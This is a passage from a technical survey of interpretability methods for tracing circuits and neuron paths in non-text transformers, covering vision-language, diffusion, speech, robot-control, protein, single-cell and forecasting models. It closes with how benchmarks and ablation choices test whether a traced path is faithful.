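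Two models were tested on answering questions, reading text in images, writing captions and matching images with captions. A caption has no single target token, so the target was a weighted average of the unembedding vectors of its words, with more weight on rarer words. The table gives the average fall in performance after masking 1% of the neurons.

| How the neurons were chosen | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
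|---|---|---|
| Score using the important heads | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Score using random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Score without heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Including the right heads clearly helps find important neurons. But a head can matter for a task without carrying any information from the image, so these paths may not start at an image patch. The score also leaves out neurons that affect the output through later layers.

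*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) finds neurons whose activation on a word depends on whether the thing that word names is in the image. Suppressing these neurons made the model worse at recognising that something was absent.

When a model writes out its reasoning, evidence from the image can reach the answer through many intermediate words. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, add up all of these routes. With $W_{ij}$ the strength of the direct link from token $i$ to a later token $j$, the total influence is

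$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where $\gamma$ controls the weight of longer routes. Suppose a patch has a direct link of 0.05 to the answer. It also has links of 0.4 to each of five intermediate words, which have links of 0.5 to the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, each indirect route contributes 0.2 and the total is 1.05. Following only the strongest route would give 0.2.

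In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a police officer's cap was important evidence. Its patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct links, 51st by the strongest route and 2nd by the sum of all routes.

Image patches also tended to score lower than words, even when the answer depended on the picture. Yuan and colleagues corrected this by measuring how much less likely the response becomes when they mask the whole image or the whole text, then rescaling the patch scores to match. Their rankings outperformed seven other methods in tests that remove or restore the top tokens. But those tests also measure the likelihood of the response, which gives the rescaled scores an advantage. The links come only from attention, so the method does not show which neurons process the evidence.

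### Tracing a single denoising step

A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and applies the same network several times, removing some of the noise at each step. FLUX.1[schnell] takes four steps. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, it processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens. In the first 19 layers, images and text have separate residual streams and separate MLPs, and exchange information only through attention. The next 38 layers process the two streams together.

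Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted circuit tracing to this design. One difficulty is that the input to each MLP changes in character as the image emerges from the noise. They therefore gave each transcoder the timestep $t$, which rescales and shifts its input $x$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

They trained 32 such transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 layers, with 49,152 features each. The image transcoders they retrained without the timestep worked about as well as before, but one retrained text transcoder had about twice the error and another needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features.

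As with language models, the graph describes a local replacement model for a single prompt, but here also for a single step. FLUX multiplies each MLP's output by a gate, which is constant within a step. The edge from a source feature to the target is

$$A = z\,(g \odot \text{gate})^{\top} d$$

where $z$ is the source's activation, $d$ is its output vector and $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the residual stream after the source's layer. The gradient passes through the shared attention, so a text feature can have an edge to an image feature.

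Mazur and colleagues explain the input to one feature, before its nonlinearity, at one layer, stream, position and step, because an image has no single logit that could serve as the target. For example, the target could be a feature for a cat's eyes at one patch in the second step. The graph shows what activates this feature, but not how the feature changes the finished image, because it excludes the last 41 layers.

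A graph for an image feature typically has over 10,000 nodes. Adding up each feature's contributions across positions reduces this to about 900, and pruning leaves about 310. The resulting graph is readable, but the summing can hide a feature whose contribution to the target is positive at one position and negative at another.

### How well the diffusion graphs match the model

Mazur and colleagues first replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, without correcting the transcoders' errors, and generated images for 512 prompts. The final image vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with those of the original model. The images kept their overall composition but differed in fine details.

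In the pruned graphs, features accounted for 84% of the input to text targets but only 46% for image targets. Another 30% of the input to image targets came from error nodes, which include transcoder errors and features not yet expanded when the search ended.

Mazur and colleagues ran the ablation test on the original model. For each of 86 graphs, they removed 30 influential features one at a time and measured the effect on the others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs with image targets, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in a similar test on a language model. The correlation averaged 0.55 for text targets, even though features account for more of their input, so a graph with small errors can still rank effects poorly.

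### From the prompt to the picture

To see how influence changes during generation, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at four noise levels. They repeated this on FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and SD3.5-medium, which takes 40. The table gives the average percentage of influence that came from the image stream, and the rest came from the text stream.

| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | SD3.5-medium |
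|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 10.1 | 22.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 31.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 43.8 |
| 0.25 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 63.9 |

Other researchers had already found that the prompt matters most in the early steps. The graphs also show which layers and features are involved, and an intervention in FLUX.1[schnell] confirmed the timing. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

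The shift was much weaker in SD3.5-medium, and that model's graphs were less accurate. Their median rank correlation in the ablation test was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for image targets in FLUX.1[schnell]. At the first noise level, about half of the influence came from the prompt's embedding without passing through any text feature, so the graphs showed less about how the model processes the prompt.

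The graphs can also help locate a failure. Given "a room without a cat", FLUX.1[schnell] usually draws a cat, even though its text stream contains features for emptiness that respond to "without". Amplifying these features increased the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it from all 80 images. The model represents the negation, but this has little effect on the image.

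### Correcting colours

FLUX.1[schnell] often gets unusual colours wrong, such as drawing a red stop sign when the prompt is "a white stop sign". Mazur and colleagues traced how the text influences an image feature for red. They found that text features associating stop signs with red activate it, while text features for "white" suppress it. The association with red is usually stronger.

They then tried to correct the colour by suppressing the red feature together with three text features. To test whether the graph was useful for choosing the text features, they compared several ways of choosing them. A single annotator judged the results for eight prompts with 30 random seeds each, without knowing which method had produced each image. The figures are percentages of images.

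| Companion features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

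The graph's lead over joint activity in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant. The graph's features also destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 percentage points, but this difference fell to 2.5 points and was not significant when a vision-language model judged the same images. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the graph's features destroyed the strawberry with all 30 seeds.

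Mazur and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by −80, far outside its normal range. The results show that these features can be used to control colour, but they are weaker evidence of how much each feature normally contributes.

The graph had a clearer advantage in the other two models, where the vision-language model was the only judge. The comparison covered images that were red without any intervention. In FLUX.1[dev], features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases and destroyed the object in 7.2%, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for features chosen by joint activity. In SD3.5-medium, features from the graph gave the requested colour in 65.7% of cases, compared with 41.4% for features chosen by joint activity, but still destroyed a third of the objects.

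## Speech, robot control, biology and time series

Mazur and colleagues traced a single internal feature because an image has no logit to serve as the target. Many other transformers have the same problem. Speech encoders output vectors, robot controllers output movements, and forecasting models output numbers, so researchers have to construct a target, and often a counterfactual input, before they can trace a path. Protein models are easier because they predict amino acids much as language models predict words, and research on neurons has progressed furthest there. Still, nobody appears to have published a neuron path, with weighted links from one neuron to the next, in any of these fields.

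### Task heads for speech encoders

HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0 turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. They don't predict words, so they have no next-word logits. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, supplied a target by adding a task head, a one-layer network that reads the encoder's vectors and scores each possible label, such as each of 15 vowels. Because the head has its own weights, some of the performance attributed to the circuit may come from the head.

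They searched for circuits with DiscoGP, a method for text models that they adapted to speech encoders. Its units are individual weights and the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. The encoder's weights keep their values, and the search learns a mask that switches each weight and edge on or off. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so during training each mask is a random value between 0 and 1, and gradient descent shifts it towards one end. The search minimises

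$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term is small when the circuit alone gives the desired label. The second is small when the rest of the model assigns equal probability to every label, and the third is small when few weights and edges remain. The constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$ set the balance among the three terms.

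The table gives test accuracy in percent on five of the six tasks. The intact encoder has a trained head. In one control, Wei and colleagues gave the head random, fixed weights. In the other, they gave the encoder random weights too.

| Task | Encoder | Intact encoder | Circuit | Circuit, random head | Circuit, random encoder and head | Weights / edges kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | HuBERT | 79.8 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 7.6 / 3.3 |
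| Vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 3.1 / 0.6 |
| Consonants | HuBERT | 78.2 | 79.4 | 85.0 | 57.4 | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| Consonants | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 3.9 / 0.9 |
| Keywords | HuBERT | 97.8 | 91.4 | 93.9 | 79.7 | 5.0 / 3.1 |
| Keywords | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 2.7 / 1.6 |
| Emotions | HuBERT | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 58.4 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Emotions | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 58.5 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
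| Fake speech | HuBERT | 95.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 0.6 / 2.4 |
| Fake speech | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 92.0 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 1.4 / 1.3 |

The circuits are small and work about as well with a random head as with a trained one. Wei and colleagues concluded that the head does not create the circuit. That seems right, but the result also shows how flexible the masks are. A random head transforms the encoder's vectors arbitrarily, so the search must have reshaped those vectors to suit it.

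Learning a mask is evidently a form of training. The random encoder has learned nothing about speech, yet choosing which of its weights to keep gave 74.3% accuracy on vowels, well above the 55.3% of the intact, pretrained Wav2Vec 2.0. The best evidence that the circuits reflect pretraining is the gap between the pretrained and random encoders, which is 11 to 12 points for vowels and 22 to 24 for consonants. There is no gap for fake speech in Wav2Vec 2.0. About nine in ten recordings in that dataset are fake, so a classifier that always answered "fake" would also score about 90%.

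The circuits also probably do not explain how the intact models behave. On consonants, the Wav2Vec 2.0 circuit is right 81.2% of the time and the intact encoder only 48.1%, so the two must often give different answers. DiscoGP's definition allows the desired label to be either the true label or the original model's answer, but only using the model's answer would push a circuit to copy the model's mistakes. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the extra trainable masks may work somewhat like fine-tuning.

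In DiscoGP, every head can receive an edge from every earlier component, which makes about 32,500 edges in an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. Wei and colleagues noticed that the masks had already removed most of the long edges into queries and keys. To save memory, they kept edges into queries, keys and values only from the current or previous layer. This left about 12,400 edges and changed accuracy by at most 8.1 points on any task. When they cut the long edges into MLPs as well, accuracy on vowels fell to 42.2% in HuBERT and 53.9% in Wav2Vec 2.0. MLPs in these encoders seem to depend on input from much earlier layers, which a path with one neuron in every layer would not represent.

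A weight circuit does not translate directly into neurons either, because a mask can keep some of a neuron's input weights and remove others.

### Errors in speech recognition

Models that transcribe speech have logits because their output is text. Counterfactual inputs are harder to construct, since changing one word in a recording also changes the sound around it. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used white noise as the reference input in one of their main experiments. They studied Whisper, which has a 32-layer audio encoder and a 32-layer text decoder, and Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a language model. They intervened on attention blocks, MLP blocks and single heads.

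They synthesised 700 sentences in which the spoken word is unlikely but sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Glazer and colleagues then mixed each component's activation $a$ with its activation on noise:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

This often made the model write the word that was spoken. In Whisper, changing the encoder corrected 130 of 153 errors, and changing the decoder corrected 126. In Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 171 and 147 of 251. The encoder results are surprising because adding noise to the part of the model that processes sound would normally be expected to reduce accuracy. Glazer and colleagues concluded that the encoder already represents what would make sense in context, and that this can override the sound.

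The totals probably overstate how precise the intervention is. A sentence seems to count as corrected if any one of the many patches worked, and random disruption will sometimes stop a model from producing a wrong word. Evaluating the patches would also require knowing how many correct words they make wrong.

A second experiment, on why Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, isolated a much smaller unit, a single attention head. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to cause this repetition, and replaced decoder activations with those from clean recordings. Patching layer 23's cross-attention, which reads the encoder's output, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and patching layer 18's stopped it in another 13%. Intervening on just one of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed 78.1% of repetitions. Patching self-attention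 or MLP blocks had no measurable effect, so MLP neurons are probably a poor place to start looking for the cause, unless several blocks act together.

Similar loops appeared when Glazer and colleagues skipped the encoder's last layers and gave the decoder vectors from earlier layers. The output began to repeat at about layer 27, and around 60% of samples showed repetition before it stopped in the final two layers. The loops may therefore begin when cross-attention reads vectors that the encoder has not fully processed, although the two experiments were separate.

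### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) tested two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* In both, a vision-language model processes the images and instruction. A second transformer, the action expert, then produces the movements by transforming random noise step by step, much as a diffusion model produces an image.

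No logit stands for "move left", so Wulff and Cangelosi used the model's training loss as the target. Let $x_0$ be the noise and $x_1$ the movement that a person demonstrated. The model receives a mixture of the two and predicts a velocity $v$, the direction from noise to movement:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert v - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

Suppose a movement is described by one number, with $x_0 = 0.2$ and $x_1 = 1.0$, so the right velocity is 0.8. With the original instruction, the model predicts 0.7, and the loss is 0.01. With a changed instruction, it predicts 0.3, and the loss rises to 0.25. If restoring one layer's original activation raises the prediction to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.04, so the layer's effect is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21.

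Wulff and Cangelosi created counterfactual inputs by changing the instructions. They replaced a word with a synonym or a broader term ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed a direction, named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks. Their unit was the output of each attention layer in the action expert, before the MLP.

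In attribution patching, reversing a direction had the largest effects, mainly in early layers. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, its effect was about the same as that of using a synonym. The effects in that model also followed a regular pattern across layers, which matches its design, since only every fourth layer receives the instruction from the vision-language model. Wulff and Cangelosi treat this link between the pattern and the design as a hypothesis because the two models differ in many other ways.

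They then repeated part of the analysis with real patching. The table gives the correlation between estimated and real effects.

| Model | Correlation of effects | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Attribution patching's estimates are an excellent substitute for real patching in GR00T N1.7 but almost worthless in π0.5. In most π0.5 layers they are too small, especially in early layers such as 0, 1 and 5. The worst estimates, in layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, had the wrong sign and were too small in magnitude by a factor of at least 38. They ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0013, while the real effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35.

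These errors must come from nonlinear steps between the patched layer and the predicted velocity, not from the squared loss. A squared loss curves upwards, so a linear estimate exaggerates improvements, whereas in π0.5 it missed them. In the example above, the slope of the loss at a prediction of 0.3 is −1.0, so attribution patching would estimate an effect of 0.3 × (−1.0) = −0.30, when the real effect is −0.21. Wulff and Cangelosi also point to nonlinear interactions that accumulate in the layers after the patched one, which would explain why the estimates are worst for early layers.

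The choice of target is also a problem. The loss always measures the distance from the original demonstration, even when the changed instruction calls for a different movement. If "left" is changed to "right", a model that follows the new instruction moves away from the demonstration, as does a model that merely makes errors, so both show a large effect. The experiment therefore shows where language influences the movement but not whether the model uses it correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest testing against targets that fit the changed instruction. Another option is to use the predicted sideways velocity, whose sign shows which way the arm is about to move.

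### Neurons for speed and height

Other robot models predict their movements as special action tokens, which do have logits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues studied individual MLP neurons in two such models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. They compared each neuron's output weights with the vocabulary to find the tokens that neuron promotes most strongly.

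They concluded that training on robot data had repurposed fewer than 25% of the neurons for predicting actions. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer and were most common in the last. In a check of ten random neurons per layer, recognisable patterns were about as common as in the original vision-language model. Many of these patterns were groups of related words, even though the trained robot model outputs only actions. This evidence comes from the weights alone, and a neuron that promotes words about mice and keyboards may have no effect on how the robot moves.

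Häon and colleagues therefore intervened on OpenVLA in a simulator. They selected 10 or 20 neurons that promote words about fast movement, and similar groups for slow movement, and fixed their activations at a chosen value. The arm moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. Fixing neurons for "up" produced an average displacement of only 0.007 when they came from the early layers, compared with 0.086 for the late layers and 0.098 for all layers.

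Häon and colleagues had mixed results on a real robot arm. The arm carried a toy penguin lower when they activated neurons for "low", and the model predicted slower movements when they activated neurons for "slow". Activating random neurons had little effect, so the meaning of the chosen neurons mattered. But the groups for "high" and "fast" also made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than activating neurons.

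These neurons are plausible candidates for steps in a path, but the study did not establish what activates the "slow" neurons in normal operation or which later neurons turn their output into smaller movements. Because these models have action-token logits, the scoring rules for language models could in principle be used to identify both links.

### Repeats in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. ESM-3 and ESM-C are transformers that predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain, so the log probability of the correct one can serve as the attribution target. *Induction Meets Biology* traces how they do this when a segment occurs twice in a protein, either exactly or with mutations. A model that detects the repeat can fill a gap in one copy using the other. Both models were right over 99% of the time on exact repeats and about 79% of the time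 on repeats with mutations.

The counterfactual input has to remove the repeat but still look like a plausible protein. The researchers left the copy with the gap unchanged and replaced every amino acid in the other copy, using BLOSUM62, a table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution. For example, KLRHQ became RIKYE. They then scored attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons with integrated gradients on activations.

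To reach 85% faithfulness, the ESM-3 circuit needed about 14% of the heads and MLP blocks on exact repeats and 17% on repeats with mutations. The ESM-C circuit needed about 25% in both cases. In both models, the circuit for mutated repeats also worked on exact ones, but the circuit for exact repeats did not fully work on mutated ones.

These circuits contain most of the MLP blocks, so selecting individual neurons narrows them down much further. When the researchers kept the circuit's attention heads and only the highest-scoring neurons in each of its MLPs, about 3% of the neurons per layer in ESM-3 and 7% in ESM-C were enough for roughly 80% faithfulness. The selected neurons varied with the proteins used to find them. Across five samples, 9,461 ESM-3 neurons appeared in at least one circuit, but only 3,394 appeared in four or more. Attention heads were more consistent, with 149 of 180 appearing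 in four or more.

To find out what the stable neurons do, the researchers tested how well each neuron's activation separates amino acids with a given property from all others. Most neurons matched a single amino acid best, and many others matched a group that BLOSUM62 treats as similar. Some were most active inside repeats. The whole computation seems to work roughly as follows:

1. In early layers, heads that attend a fixed distance along the chain, together with neurons for similar amino acids, build up the context of each position.
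2. In middle layers, a few induction heads attend from the gap to the matching position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there. Neurons that respond to repeats often work against the answer.
3. In the last layers, MLP neurons adjust the final probabilities.

This study comes closer to a neuron path than any other work outside language and vision. It measured connections between groups of components, such as induction heads and MLPs, but not between individual neurons. We know which neurons matter and roughly when, but not which neurons activate which others.

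### Known biology as a check on a circuit

When a language model's neuron appears to represent a concept such as "plural subjects", usually only a person or another model judges whether it does. For proteins, decades of laboratory work provide a more independent test, which the repeat study used in several ways.

One approach is to compare neurons with an existing classification such as BLOSUM62. This risked circularity because the researchers had also used BLOSUM62 to construct the counterfactuals. They repeated the search with counterfactuals that shuffled the second copy instead, and recovered 83.29% of the neurons, including 73.5% of those that matched BLOSUM62 or other biological groups.

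Another is to check whether the circuit breaks down where the task becomes harder. Short repeats with many mutations are difficult for ordinary repeat-finding programs, and the models failed on them too. The induction heads' scores dropped sharply once mutations affected 30–40% of a repeat ten amino acids long, but only at 75–80% for repeats of 30 amino acids. So the traced mechanism fails in about the same cases as the model.

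A third kind of check uses mutants, because laboratories have measured how single changes affect a protein. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) used mutants to examine circuits of learned features in ESM2-8M, a six-layer protein model. To explain predictions about a whole protein, such as its family, they again had to add a task head. They trained it on the output of the last MLP and used its prediction as the target.

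A cross-layer transcoder replaced the MLPs, while the attention outputs stayed the same as in the original model. Features were added in order of attribution score until the circuit recovered at least 70% of the original performance or matched the full transcoder. The scores below are F1 for protein families and rank correlation for predicting the effects of mutations, and a perfect score is 1 for both.

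| Version | Protein families | Effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| All cross-layer features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Circuit of cross-layer features | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| All features, separate transcoder per layer | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The circuits used less than 1% of the features but kept 79% of the performance on families and 74% on mutations. The cross-layer transcoder was far better than separate transcoders on families, but only slightly better on mutations.

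One example is the protein GB1, which binds to antibodies. The amino acid tryptophan at position 43 is critical for this binding. A layer-1 feature was active on that tryptophan and fed into a layer-3 feature for contacts between water-repelling amino acids. In a mutant with the tryptophan replaced, which had worked badly in laboratory tests, the layer-1 feature switched off and the layer-3 feature weakened. In a mutant that worked unusually well, both features stayed active and a new one appeared for amino acids that face the protein's interior.

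The circuit for protein kinases, enzymes that control signals in cells, is similarly plausible. A feature for the amino acid arginine leads to one for "HRD", a three-letter motif in the active site that contains arginine. But Tsui and colleagues chose which features to display partly because annotations existed for them, so features for unknown biology, or for no biology at all, were less likely to appear. The graphs also show the most active features, which may not be the ones that most influence the prediction. Because attention is held fixed, the graphs can't show how the model combines information from distant parts of the protein chain.

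*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends cross-layer transcoders to ProGen3, a mixture-of-experts model that generates new proteins.

### A correct answer from the wrong evidence

A model's agreement with a biological rule can mislead when the rule is very common. Proteins usually start with methionine, and ESM2-8M nearly always predicts methionine when the first amino acid is hidden. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced this prediction through attention heads and MLP blocks, using the methionine logit minus the highest competing logit as the target.

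A head in the last layer attends to a special token that marks the start of the chain and uses it to write a signal for methionine. A head in layer 1 helps form the query that directs the last-layer head to that token. When Jedryszek and Crook kept only the last-layer head at the hidden position, the model predicted methionine for 5% of sequences. With only the layer-1 head, it did so for 50%, and with both, for 100%. Adding the two heads' separate outputs gave 15%, so the prediction depends on the link between them, which a ranking of single heads would not reveal.

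The model still predicted methionine for most of 500 proteins whose recorded first amino acid was not methionine. Cells often remove the first methionine after making a protein, so some of these predictions may be correct for the original chain. But the model also predicted methionine for shuffled proteins and random strings. In a chain that otherwise contained only alanine, methionine's logit stayed about the same as the chain grew, while alanine's rose and overtook it at nine or ten amino acids. The circuit favors methionine by default at the first position, and the model predicts another amino acid only when other evidence raises that amino acid's logit above methionine's.

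If Jedryszek and Crook had tested only typical proteins, they could have mistaken this for recognition of a biological signal. A useful biological check therefore needs cases where the rule conflicts with the evidence.

### Genes as words

Cell2Sentence, a language model for biology, represents a cell as a list of gene names, ordered mainly by how active each gene is. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) took a 410-million-parameter version that names a cell's type and trained a transcoder for each of its MLPs. They chose a strongly active feature at the last token of the prompt and traced back from it, rather than from the logit of the model's text answer.

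The transcoders were only a rough substitute for the MLPs. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the average loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLPs entirely raised it to 12.67. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 8% to 1% with the transcoders.

The model also splits gene names into fragments, and many features respond to a fragment rather than a gene. For example, one feature was active on "OL" in GOLGA4, GOLGA8A and GOLPH3. Hosokawa and colleagues inspected 20 random features from one layer and could link seven to a specific gene or gene family.

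For a cell from the lining of an artery, the model answered correctly, and the circuit included features for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, three genes typical of such cells. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the three genes were in the prompt and Hosokawa and colleagues picked them out of a large circuit in which many other features had no clear biological meaning. They reported no test of whether suppressing these features changes the answer. A natural counterfactual test would move VWF far down the list, as if the gene were less active, and check whether the model names a different cell type.

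### Forecasts made of bins or patches

Models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand, have to turn numbers into tokens. Amazon's original Chronos models divide each value by the series' average absolute value and assign the result to one of about 4,000 bins. They then predict a probability for each bin. This provides logits, but a single bin's logit is a poor target for attribution because neighbouring bins represent almost the same value.

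The average forecast, $\sum_b p_b c_b$, where $p_b$ is a bin's probability and $c_b$ its centre, is a better attribution target than the probability of a single bin. Suppose the bins centred on 1.29, 1.30 and 1.31 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and ablating a neuron changes them to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The probability of the middle bin falls by two-thirds, but the average forecast moves only from 1.300 to 1.304. However, the average stays the same if probability moves equally from the middle bin to the bins on either side, even though the forecast becomes less certain.

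Dividing a series by its average complicates counterfactual inputs. The series 10, 10, 10, 70 has an average of 25, so the model receives 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.8. If we remove the spike by changing 70 to 10, the average drops to 10 and every value becomes 1.0. All four tokens then differ from the original, so patching would mix the effect of the spike with the effect of the new scale. Keeping the original scale of 25 avoids this, because only the last token changes, from 2.8 to 0.4.

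Other forecasting models group neighbouring time steps into patches, as vision transformers do with pixels. Many output numbers directly, so one future value can serve as the attribution target. But if 32 hourly readings form one token, an attribution to that token does not show which hour mattered, and a neuron may respond to the shape of the whole patch. Moving the patch boundaries by a few hours changes every token even though the series is the same, so a path that depends on the boundaries would reflect the tokenisation more than the series.

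## Testing whether a traced path is right

The tracing methods in the previous sections return a path whether or not the model relies on it. To show that the model does rely on it, researchers have to change the model and see whether its output changes as the path would lead them to expect. The result depends on what they remove, what they put in its place and what they compare it with.

### The shared benchmark

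The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare methods on the same prompts and counterfactual inputs. Its circuit tests cover name completion, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from ARC. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each used only on tasks that suit it. Final scores come from a private test set, which for name completion contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

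A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Matryoshka attribution leads on CPR, where higher is better. The earlier table comparing RelP with other methods uses CMD, for which a perfect score is 0.

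Large circuits dominate CPR, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues pointed out. They also dominate CMD, because half the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, drawing straight lines between the ten measured points gives a CMD of about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, almost exactly what random circuits score. A method that recovers nothing up to 10% of the connections and everything from 20% onwards would score about 0.15, even though its small circuits are useless. A leading score therefore means that a method ranks connections well overall, but the circuits people read are usually small and need a separate test.

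The benchmark also favours methods that use the same kind of ablation as the final test. For name completion in GPT-2, attribution patching on connections had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual inputs but 0.29 with average activations. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly, had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but did much worse in Qwen2.5, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and the best individual connections may not make the best circuit.

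The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so traced connections can be checked against the true ones. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores and 28% for exact patching.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a later competition on the benchmark, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

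Mueller and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoder features are no better than "neurons" for locating concepts. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of any hidden vector, including the residual stream, so this result doesn't show whether MLP neurons or learned features make better steps in a path.

### What replaces the ablated units

Changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose the target, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", equals the sum of two neurons' activations. Neuron $p$ is active before any form of "to be" and happens to favour "are". Neuron $q$ responds to whether the subject is plural.

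| Neuron | On "The parents" | Dataset average | On "The parent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| $q$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With counterfactual ablation, the target is 4 in the full model and 3 − 1 = 2 with both neurons ablated. A circuit that contains only $p$ also gives 2, so its faithfulness is 0, while one that contains only $q$ gives 3 + 1 = 4, so its faithfulness is 1.

| Ablation | Faithfulness of $p$ alone | Faithfulness of $q$ alone |
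|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 1 |

These results are all correct. Zero ablation measures $p$'s contribution to the model's general preference for "are", while counterfactual ablation measures only the effect of what differs between the two sentences.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* measured such differences on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. The original evaluation mean-ablated whole nodes and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, raised the median well above 100%. Taking replacement values from a single counterfactual sentence instead of an average lowered the scores. Scores varied enormously between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not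 on many individual prompts.

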